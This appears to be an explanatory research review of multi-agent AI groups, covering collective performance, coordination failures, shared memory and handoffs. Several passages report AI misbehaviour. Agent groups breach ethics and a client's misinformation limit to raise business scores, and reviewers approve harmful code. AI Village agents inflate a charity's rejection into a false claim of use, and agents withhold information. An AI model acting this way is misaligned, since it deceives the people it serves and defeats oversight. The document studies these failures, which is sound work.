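Whether returns follow a power law or a logarithm matters a great deal in a feedback loop. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 20% more research than the last and lets the same computers run twice as many agents. If the pace of research grows as n^0.6, where n is the number of agents, it rises by 52% with each doubling. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 79% as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the number of agents adds only a fixed amount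 to the pace. If that amount equals the starting pace, the first few doublings of efficiency still come faster and faster, but from the seventh onwards each takes longer than the one before.

There isn't yet enough data to tell which pattern would hold. Naam extrapolates from results for groups of around 100 agents to a billion, and acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than one would like. In those experiments, the tasks are fixed, the AI model stays the same, and nothing a group discovers makes its members more capable. The models that predict acceleration include that feedback, but the benefit of extra researchers is an assumption in them, not a measurement from groups of agents.

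### When speed becomes capability

If agents work on improving AI, a faster group may eventually have more capable members. Understanding AI makes this argument in reply to the view that groups only save time. The research makes the next model more capable, though not the agents that run the experiments, and a group that finishes a year's research in four months delivers that model eight months sooner. Brown doesn't expect groups to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

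Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects a larger effect from automation as a whole (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He thinks capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research.

The measurements so far show a smaller effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing gave consistent results. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested the model on five tasks as part of a preliminary assessment of whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. These figures cover all uses of AI,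 not just groups of agents, and don't measure whether the experiments became more useful. But they suggest that other things limit research, such as the hardware for running experiments.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related objection to many forecasts of rapid progress. More research effort helps only if a field can use it in parallel, so forecasters need to know how fast fields are getting better at this as well as how fast research effort is growing.

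This ability may be improving quickly in groups of agents. Brown says that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents distracted them. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with shared objectives and tools for sending messages. During an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents divided up work and pooled their findings without being told to. Understanding AI also points out that AI research resembles the long, checkable tasks on which Park and colleagues found teams most useful. For both reasons, Ord's range may be too low for later models doing research.

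## Why do some groups do worse than one good agent?

Adding agents can also make the result worse. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes two models that did worse together than one did alone. Some failures of this kind happen because agents wait for a manager or lose information in messages. Researchers have found several other causes and tested remedies for most of them.

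### Steps that depend on one another

Dividing the work gains little when each step needs the result of the one before. The study by Kim and colleagues shows how much worse a group can then do than a single agent. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks; the first two versions covered 180, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. The table shows how two of the arrangements changed the average score relative to a single agent.

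| Tasks | Single agent's score | Group with a manager | Independent agents, outputs joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19% | +2% |
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Software repairs | 0.522 | −3% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −1% | −11% |

The study's worst result, the 70% loss on planning, came from the independent agents, which are not a group in the sense used here. Among agents that communicated, the worst result was the managed group's 50% loss.

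Judging from the agents' logs, planning and financial analysis may have come out so differently because the financial work was easier to divide usefully. In the planning task, a single agent crafted a Minecraft item by looking up the recipe and putting the materials in place. A managed group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations.

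The paper describes the matched resource in one place as the maximum number of iterations and in another as thinking tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt. Groups that communicated took between 3.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. If thinking tokens were equal, a single agent had about 670 per turn, while an agent in the kind of group that took the most turns had about 110.

Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They derive this rule from a statistical model of all the configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236s, where s is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at s = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set (the software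 repairs and command-line tasks).

The exact threshold is uncertain because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for the 0.236 also weakens once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same task set. In one exception, groups that debated gained 5.6% on office tasks even though a single agent already scored 0.629. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

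The paper's "error amplification" factors are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating groups, 5.1 for groups that combine a manager with messages between workers, and 4.4 for managed groups. Measured by failed tasks, error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. It is also unclear what the 17.2 represents, since the paper counts no coordination failures among independent agents.

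One remedy is to have a manager check the workers' results. Managed groups contradicted themselves less and left out less of the necessary context, but they still scored only half as high as the single agent on planning. Choosing the arrangement to suit the task worked better. The statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice, but it did not predict scores well on entirely new kinds of tasks. Managed groups that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on web research than groups made up only of the strong model.

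### Expertise averaged away

A group wastes its best member's ability if everyone has equal influence. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The team's error was the sum of the differences between its rank for each item and NASA's. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking.

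In the first task, the teams' error was 79% higher than that of their expert working alone. Telling the teams who the expert was didn't help, as their error was then 82% higher. In a similar task about survival at sea, the figures were 56% without naming the expert and 59% with naming. Naming the expert seemed to help somewhat in a third task, ranking candidates for student president, where the excess error fell from 99% to 74%. Older studies cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who that is.

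The agents tended to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another agent proposed a position in between. Suppose the expert correctly puts an item 13th and the other three agents put it 5th. If all four rankings count equally, the average is 7th, six places off. The average would be four places off in a team of two and seven in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of two, four and eight and found that larger teams did fall further behind their expert. On two of the three tasks, teams did worse when members compromised more and better when they deferred to the expert, although these correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses.

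These experiments used small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini). Pappu and colleagues also built teams from different and mostly stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for some tests. They gave these teams 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Here, the expert on each question was whichever model did best on it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

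| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to the last column, the score a team would get if it always picked a correct answer when any member had one. On most of the tests, no single model comes close to that score. The teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four tests, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500.

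These figures come from teams that didn't know which model was the expert, although the paper's conclusion claims the same losses for teams that did. For teams that knew, the shortfall from the last column was 4% to 24%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five tests. Naming the expert therefore worked much better here than in the survival tasks. It isn't a practical remedy for new questions, though, because the researchers had to score every model's answers to identify the expert.

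An operator who knows only which model is generally stronger can let it go first. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that did well alone often did worse in pairs, and that having the stronger one start closed much of the gap. Forcing a team to defer to one member, however, could make it more vulnerable to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the teams' results hardly suffered, possibly because the others diluted its influence as they had the expert's.

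### Agents that talk each other out of correct answers

Discussion can also lower accuracy when all the agents are equally able. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this with two probabilities. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the expected change in that share is

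(1 − p)a − pb

The first term is the gain from agents that correct a mistake, and the second is the loss from agents that abandon a correct answer. The two are equal at the threshold p* = a/(a + b). Discussion helps on average when p is below p*, and hurts when p is above it because there are then so many right agents to mislead and so few wrong ones to correct.

Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents (a = 0.3) and misleads 10% of the right ones (b = 0.1). The threshold is then 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. A group that starts at 80% accuracy gets worse, even though discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. After one round, 72% of the agents have stayed right and 6% have been corrected, so accuracy is 78%. After two rounds it is 76.8%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%. Both groups approach 75%, and each round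 removes 40% of the remaining distance.

In the model, a and b stay the same however many agents are right, but real agents may switch more readily when most of the others disagree with them. Still, if the model is roughly right, no single figure, such as Kim's 45%, can be the threshold for every task, because the threshold depends on how often discussion corrects agents and how often it misleads them.

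Discussion also makes agents' mistakes more alike, which weakens a vote. If five agents answer a two-choice question independently and each has an 80% chance of being right, a majority vote has a 94% chance of being right. If the agents first talk until they all agree, voting can't improve on the answer they agreed on. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on MMLU-Pro, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

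The simplest remedy is to vote before any discussion. In the same experiment, a vote over the first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens, with accuracy only 0.8 points lower, a difference well within chance. Another remedy is a checker that blocks harmful changes. In the example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a checker that lets every correction through and blocks 90% of the harmful changes lowers b to 0.01 and raises the threshold to 97%. If the group starts at 80% accuracy, discussion helps on average as long as the checker blocks more than a quarter of the harmful changes. The experimental evidence for checkers is weaker. In a small test on 80 Python problems, debate with verification scored 8.7 points higher than a placebo with irrelevant messages, but the interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8.

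Using different models could make the agents' mistakes less alike. Combining Llama 3.1 8B with another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, had this effect but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points.

### Groups that split into camps

Sometimes the agents settle on several answers instead of one. Hidenori Tanaka and Elizabeth Pavlova studied this with a "flag game", in which each agent sees only a small piece of a country's flag and the agents must work out the country by talking to each other. NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) presents the game as joint work with Harvard University's Center for Brain Science.

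NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* found that average accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups. According to the paper, each extra agent brings another piece of the flag but may also bring another interpretation, so adding agents can increase support for both the right answer and a competing one.

The flags of Mexico and Italy illustrate how this can happen. Both have green, white and red vertical stripes, but Mexico's also has an emblem in the middle. Suppose the hidden flag is Mexico's and one piece in five shows part of the emblem. With five agents, there is a 33% chance that nobody sees the emblem. With 16 agents the chance is 3%, and with 32 it is below 0.1%. Going from 16 to 32 agents raises the chance that someone sees the emblem by only about 3 percentage points, but it also adds about 13 agents whose pieces fit Italy just as well.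 If many of them guess Italy, they can reinforce each other's mistake.

This example shows how extra agents can stop helping while the potential for disagreement keeps growing. It doesn't explain why the peak was at 16, and other tasks will have other limits. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), a trade-press report, also says that whether a group splits depends on the task. Kim and colleagues found that performance in web research peaked at seven agents for groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and at fewer for debating groups running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

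The flag game directly supports one remedy, which is to use a smaller group. Operators would have to find the right size by trying several on their task. The researchers also recommend paying attention to how agents communicate and who coordinates them, which is sensible but harder to apply than a limit on group size.

### Too little interaction

A group can't benefit from its members if they ignore each other. Most of the test posts that Li and colleagues made on Moltbook got no reply. An unanswered post contains only one agent's work, so it can't pass their Superminds Test, however many agents are on the platform.

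The Moltbook result shows the problem but not how to fix it, and more messages alone may not be enough. In the study by Kim and colleagues, groups with both a manager and messages between workers took 60% more turns than groups with only a manager, and succeeded slightly less often (45.2% against 46.3%).

Some agents also keep useful information to themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by sharing and each was told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 agents reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication at a time. They found that some models were not competent enough at the task, while several capable ones withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

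Explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of the less competent models, and a small reward for sharing helped those that had withheld information. Because the two problems had different remedies, an operator who sees a silent group should find out whether its agents are unable to cooperate or are able to but don't.

### Success on the wrong measure

A group can also score higher than a single agent on its main goal by breaking rules. Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic and the research programme MATS gave single agents and groups 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026).

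In ten tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases brought by US federal agencies, such as one about discriminatory lending. AI graders scored each proposal's business value and how well it followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers scored these programs by running them.

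With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, their ethics scores were 2.9 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals got high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.3 points without refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the groups' work less ethical.

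In the news task, for example, the instructions asked for as many views as possible with less than 5% misinformation among the top 50 articles. In one run, one agent in the group wrote documentation that gave limiting misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be misinformation. The group's program got 4.1 million views, but 88% of its recommendations were misinformation. A single agent's program got 2.7 million views with 20% misinformation, which also broke the client's limit, but by far less.

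Splitting the work contributed to this. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical questions that a single agent considered because it handled the whole task. Some consultants did raise concerns, but colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The gap varied between models. The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

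| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, similar to those of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models showed no general gap. With GPT-4.1, single agents and groups both had low ethics scores. With GPT-5-mini, groups often did worse than single agents on business goals, partly because the agents failed to send emails in the right format.

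The higher business scores don't prove a coordination gain, because Shen and colleagues did not match the groups and single agents on tokens or money. They gave single agents extra iterations on the software tasks and asked them to simulate a discussion among consultants on the other tasks, but they didn't compare the groups with the best of several independent attempts.

Using a better-trained model helped most. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between single agents and groups in consultancy and sepsis treatment. In news recommendations it made both more ethical by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. Changing the organisation helped much less. Across 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, none of these features had a strong effect on ethics.

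Review by other agents also worked poorly. The software teams already required a second agent to approve each change, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run, the reviewer had written a more balanced ranking method but still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues say that simple forms of review did not close the gap, though they give no figures. Their tests of the finished programs did catch the problem, because those tests measured misinformation as well as views.

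## Where is a group's knowledge kept?

An agent that has spent a day repairing a program may know that one test fails at random, that another agent understands the database and that a certain file should be left alone. If a new agent takes over, whether each piece of this knowledge survives depends on where it is kept. The table lists the main places and what happens to the knowledge in each when a fresh copy of the same model replaces one member of the group.

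| Place | What it may hold | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers set in training) | General knowledge and skills | Nothing changes, because the copy has the same weights |
| Context window | Recent observations and reasoning | Disappears unless the operator saves the text and passes it on |
| Private notes | The agent's own lessons and plans | Survive only if the newcomer gets access to them |
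| Shared store | Logs, decisions, advice | Survives, but helps only if newcomers find and read it |
| Finished products | Working code, proofs, reports | Survive, usually without the reasons and the failed attempts |
| Habits of working together | Who reviews what, how agents claim tasks | Survive in part, among the members who stay |

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* that most agents' weights stay fixed after deployment. Anything new therefore has to be stored outside the weights. If a different model takes over, the first row changes too.

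### Knowing who knows what

Nobody in a group needs to know everything if each member knows whom to ask. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner named this arrangement transactive memory. It consists of what each member knows and what each knows about the others' knowledge. Psychologists first studied it in couples and families, and later in teams at work.

Knowledge of who knows what is spread over all the members of a group, so some of it is lost whenever a member leaves. A file, by contrast, stays intact when its author leaves, and a backup can restore it if someone deletes it. In a group of five, each member has an impression of the four others, which makes 20 impressions. When one member leaves, the group loses that member's four impressions, and the others' four impressions of that member describe somebody who is no longer there. The departure therefore affects 8 of the 20 impressions,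 or 40%, although the group has lost only a fifth of its members. In a group of n, the share is 2/n.

If a fresh copy of the same model replaces the agent that knew the database, the other agents are still right about its general abilities but wrong about its experience. They may not notice, because the new copy can have the same name and writing style.

One remedy is to write the directory down. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), Wu, Luo and colleagues describe a memory system that keeps a profile of each agent's specialities, estimated skill at each type of task, past collaborations and overall success rate. A second list records which combinations of agents suit which tasks, and the system uses both to assign roles. On coding, research and database tasks, the full system improved long-run performance over the baseline with every model tested.

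A written directory remains when agents leave, but it can go out of date. Suppose a profile records 60 successes in 100 tasks, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time takes over the role. If the profile shows a running average, it will have risen to only 65% after another 20 tasks (78 successes in 120), and the system will keep giving the new model too little work.

### Copies, newcomers and tests of persistence

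An operator can copy an AI agent together with its memory, which no employer can do with a person. A model's next output depends on its weights and the text in its context, so a new agent with the same model, text and tools starts in practically the same position as the old one. Liu's results with complete records support this. Copying works only if the operator has saved the text and it fits in the context window. Copies also share the original's mistakes, so even a well-informed agent's copies don't provide independent opinions.

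Unlike a human recruit, a fresh copy of an agent starts with everything in its predecessor's weights, even if it has no memory of the group's work. This can invalidate a test of whether the group's knowledge persists, because new members may answer from training rather than from what the group stored. Suppose a group works on a popular programming library for a week and then answers 90% of questions about it correctly. The experimenter replaces every member with a fresh copy that can read the group's store, and the new group also scores 90%. If the library's manual was in the training data, fresh copies with an empty store might score 88%. The week's work would then have added only two percentage points, and the test would show almost nothing about the group's memory.

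A test of whether a group's knowledge persists has to use knowledge that the model did not already have, such as randomly generated rules, an invented company's records or events from after its training. The experimenter should still test newcomers without access to the group's stored knowledge, since a model can often guess part of an invented world. If the experimenter publishes the test, later models may learn the answers in training.

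### How a shared store works

The designer of a shared store has to decide what agents write into it, how to organise the material, who may change it and how agents find things later. Fu and colleagues made each of these choices explicit in their SoMem system, although they tested it on one agent's memory of conversations and not on a group.

SoMem saves every interaction unchanged. An agent then writes pages on particular topics, such as someone's work history, and gives each statement a date and a link to the original record. The agent can rewrite and regroup these pages but can't alter the originals, and ordinary software rejects edits that contain broken links. The same software builds a timeline, a list of recent entries and an index of links from the pages, so the agent doesn't have to keep several versions consistent. To answer a question, the agent searches by exact words or by meaning,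 reads what it finds and goes back to the originals when a summary isn't enough.

On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations, this method answered 89.0% correctly, compared with 86.3% for the next-best memory system and 84.2% for the same model reading the entire history. Blocking access to the original records lowered accuracy more than blocking access to the topic pages. Other models could also use the finished memory, which suggests that a group could keep its memory when it changes models.

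A store can also hold agents' actions instead of their conclusions. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) apply Wegner's term to such a store. They cut successful runs into five-action pieces and filed each piece under the situation in which it began. An agent that searches the store gets the five actions an earlier agent took in a similar situation. This differs from transactive memory in Wegner's sense because a record remains useful after the agent that produced it has gone.

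Agents running on 34 different models used the store. In a text-based world of household tasks, their success rate was 47% without the store and 55% when they retrieved records with a simple search by similarity. A ranking program that had learned which records help raised the rate to 64%. In a test of web browsing, the store added only two successes in 88 tasks. Agents benefited from the records of weaker models as well as stronger ones. Some of the household tests had room layouts that also appeared in the store, so the gain might be smaller in unfamiliar surroundings.

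Wu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for who may read and change the store. If every agent has only private notes, specialists keep their own experience, but a lesson spreads only when an agent mentions it. With one common store, every agent can use every lesson, but searches return more irrelevant material as more agents write to it. In a mixed arrangement, agents keep their task histories private and share general procedures and statistics about the team.

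### Keeping the originals

An agent that summarises a document has to guess what later readers will need. This is especially hard in an organisation, where decisions change and several versions circulate. Some memory systems extract facts from each document and overwrite an old fact when a new one contradicts it, so nobody can later look up what a policy was before it changed.

Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) designed *Mem++* to postpone the choice until someone asks a question. It stores every document whole, with its date and, if known, its author, and no language model rewrites anything. If a question concerns a particular date, the system first excludes all later documents. It then ranks the rest by shared words, by author and by similarity of meaning, and combines the rankings with the formula

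score = sum of w ÷ (60 + r)

where r is the document's position in a ranking, starting from 0, and w is the weight of that ranking. In the test described below, meaning had a weight of 4 and words a weight of 1. A document in first place by meaning and eleventh by words scores 4/60 + 1/70, or about 0.081. With the places reversed, it scores 1/60 + 4/70, or about 0.074. The language model that answers the question receives the top documents with their dates and decides which version applies.

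The test, OrgMemBench, asks 73 questions about 443 documents from a fictional organisation, covering 18 months. A language model grades each answer against a list of expected points. The table gives scores out of 100, with GPT-4.1 mini as the answering model. "Plain retrieval" splits the documents into chunks and returns those closest in meaning to the question. Zep extracts facts and stores the period in which each one was true. Mem0 also extracts facts but may overwrite them.

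| Type of question (number) | Mem++ | Plain retrieval | Zep | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced decisions (15) | 67.7 | 66.1 | 31.4 | 40.8 |
| Origin of decisions (15) | 65.9 | 79.7 | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| Two kinds of date (7) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 23.0 | 50.0 |
| State of affairs on a past date (15) | 83.0 | 40.9 | 76.8 | 25.1 |
| Chains of justification (15) | 21.5 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 14.4 |
| Contradictions (6) | 47.2 | 75.4 | 43.3 | 52.8 |
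| All questions (73) | 57.6 | 55.0 | 41.0 | 36.9 |

Mem++ leads plain retrieval only because of the 15 questions about a past date, the only ones for which it could exclude later documents. On the other 58 questions, plain retrieval averages about 59 and Mem++ about 51. Plain retrieval with a date filter might therefore beat Mem++. The overall lead of 2.6 points is also close to the noise. When Yehia and colleagues switched off the author ranking in a separate test with another answering model, the score moved by 2.0 points even though the retrieved text was unchanged.

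The evidence for keeping original text is stronger than the evidence for Mem++ itself. Mem++ and plain retrieval both keep the original text, and with two different answering models they scored 7 to 13 points higher than the best of the four systems that extract facts or notes. However, the test covered only one invented organisation and used 73 questions.

The model scored only 17.8 when given the complete record. Yehia and colleagues take this as a sign that a model with everything in view still can't tell which version holds. The benchmark's software may be a simpler explanation. It passes on only the first 40,000 characters of what a memory system supplies, or roughly 10,000 tokens, and the complete record has about 256,000 tokens. If that limit also applied here, the model never saw most of the record.

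### Returning to a changed workspace

An accurate note can become outdated before anyone uses it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a travel plan in its memory when it leaves its team. While it is away, the rest of the team changes the hotel and the railway changes the departure time. The old plan is still relevant, so a search will find it, but acting on it would be a mistake.

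Some changes are explicit, as when a new booking replaces an old one. Others are implicit. If the team changes its destination, an earlier recommendation of a train becomes useless, although no later message mentions the train. TRACE checks for both kinds when an agent returns:

1. It combines a record of the agent's knowledge at departure with a log of what has changed since.
2. It removes notes that the log explicitly replaces or revokes.
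3. A broad scan proposes later events that might undermine each remaining note, and a second check decides whether they really do.
4. It tests whether the agent may see the note, whether the note is still in force, whether it applies to the current task and whether its source is on record.
5. It selects notes that cover the agent's unfinished duties within a size limit. If it can't cover them, it blocks the return or starts the agent afresh.

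Xiong and colleagues compared this with two simple policies: restoring the old memory in full and starting with an empty one. In one test, the returning agent's old information was out of date in half of the cases. These are the percentages with a Qwen model.

| Policy | Valid information kept | Invalid information rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.1 |
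| Start empty | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| TRACE | 96.0 | 98.8 | 94.3 |

TRACE sorted the notes far better, but its agents answered slightly fewer questions correctly than agents with an empty memory. The questions evidently didn't require the old memory, so this test can show whether a system filters notes well but not whether the notes it keeps are useful.

A test of implicit changes, called STALE Type II, gives better evidence of usefulness. Compared with the best other method tested, TRACE raised overall accuracy from 30% to 52% with Qwen, from 70% to 89% with a Gemini model, and from 27% to 54% with a DeepSeek model. It brought no consistent gain when the changes were explicit. In a separate comparison with Qwen, it used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the lower-token methods. Its accuracy in the Qwen comparison also fell from 73% after the shortest absence to 43% after the longest, while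 token use doubled.

In that comparison, a system called CUPMem, which updates its account of the situation as each piece of news arrives, did better still, scoring 81% to TRACE's 59%, but it used four times as many tokens. This seems to contradict the lesson of Mem++ that documents are best left alone until someone asks a question. But the other systems on OrgMemBench did badly at least partly because they had thrown information away, and a system can keep every original and still work out early what each change makes obsolete. Yehia and colleagues saw no benefit from marking replaced versions, but their search didn't use the marks, so the experiment couldn't show whether agents would have benefited from them.

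### Conclusions that outlive their reasons

The reasons for a decision are harder to preserve than the decision itself. On OrgMemBench, no system scored above 23 on chains of justification. The AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue shared goals with their own computers and a group chat, shows how reasons disappear. Christine Kozobarich, an observer of the project, describes it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

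After every 40 actions, an agent in the Village decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. The next session starts from the condensed version. Condensing tends to keep a statement such as "I checked this document" and drop the doubts and the details of the check. Suppose each round keeps a conclusion with probability 0.98 and its caveat with probability 0.8. After ten rounds, the conclusion has an 82% chance of surviving and the caveat an 11% chance. Within a session, agents often catch such errors by looking at their action logs. In later sessions they have only the conclusion, and other agents may already have built on it.

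In one campaign, the Village's agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and got a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and noted that all future messages should mention the reply. By the end, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

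Corrections from outside don't always help. The agents once voted a member out of a game after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed that the failure was real, but one agent still wrote in its memory that the member had falsely claimed technical problems. In a controlled experiment that Xiong and colleagues cite, misleading group discussion followed by memory consolidation made a large Qwen model give wrong answers to 57% of the questions it had initially answered correctly.

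Writing more doesn't solve the problem either. Kozobarich reports that the agents write guides for newcomers without telling newcomers about them, and compile lessons that they later relearn. They can now search the Village's history but still make little use of it. These are field observations without a comparison group, so they show that such failures happen but not how often, or whether a different memory format would prevent them.

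### Note-keeping rules as selection

Every store has some rule for what gets in, even if the rule is that everything does. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues argue that such rules act on notes as a breeder acts on animals. Agents produce many candidate notes, the rule lets some of them persist, and those shape what later agents do and write. They describe four kinds of rule:

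| Rule | What it favours | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Whatever agents happen to write | False notes persist |
| Apply written principles automatically | Notes that comply with the principles | The principles have gaps |
| Keep what passes a test | Measurable performance | Notes do well on the test without being good |
| Ask a person to approve each note | Sound judgement, distinct roles | The person is slow or biased |

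The Heifer claim fits this account. The agents kept it because they expected it to persuade people, and nothing in their procedure favoured true notes. A system that keeps every document, as Mem++ does, selects among them when it reads them instead of when it stores them. On OrgMemBench, only about 19 of the 50 documents Mem++ retrieved for a question reached the answering model, so the ranking decided which ones could influence the answer.

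Cuadros and colleagues recommend different rules for different kinds of material. An agent's own working methods should stay private, so that specialists don't all become alike and make the same mistakes. Lessons meant for the whole group need evidence and approval, whereas old research records need only a clear source, and notes on a current task can be temporary. When an error is corrected, the original should stay on record so that agents can learn from it.

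The evidence for all this is thin because it comes from one system, with eight principles that the system's operator approved and 12 recorded events, two of which were still only proposals. Before the rules existed, an audit found three false entries in a memory file, but nobody counted the entries it covered, so the error rate is unknown. After the rules were in place, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read, and the operator responded by adopting a principle against doing so. Cuadros and colleagues don't claim that human approval works better than the alternatives, and they call for a controlled comparison on a standard task. That comparison would need to count both the true notes each rule keeps out and the false ones it lets in.

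## How much is lost when one agent hands over to another?

When an agent takes over a real project and fails, the cause is hard to identify. The previous agent may have left something out of its notes, or may never have understood it. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to know everything a perfect note would contain. Liu's 56 text-based games, called worlds, make this possible.

### Worlds with a known answer

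In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation, and the second completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move first. If the agent takes more than three moves, the game ends. The agent wins by completing four operations. It has to work all this out from what happens on the screen. A row of five marks there shows the agent's progress.

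Each world has a list of five to eight facts that state its rules (323 facts across all worlds) and a "designer's note" that fits that world's facts into 300 characters. Another model can grade an agent's note by using it to answer a multiple-choice question about each fact, which shows whether the note states the fact correctly, misstates it or omits it. Names in the games are invented words, so a model can't recall them from training.

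Liu tested the worlds with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest of the six models in the study. The model won 95.8% of games with the designer's note and 0.6% without it. So 300 characters are enough to hold everything an agent needs to know, and even a weak model can act on them.

### Eight agents learn about as much as one agent in four games

The main experiment runs for eight games and compares a chain of eight agents, linked by 300-character notes, with a single agent that keeps its full history. The table gives average scores out of 5, which for the chain and the single agent cover games 5 to 8. The last column shows how many games the single agent needed to reach the score of the chain's eighth agent.

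| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Designer's note | Learning lost in the chain | Equivalent games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
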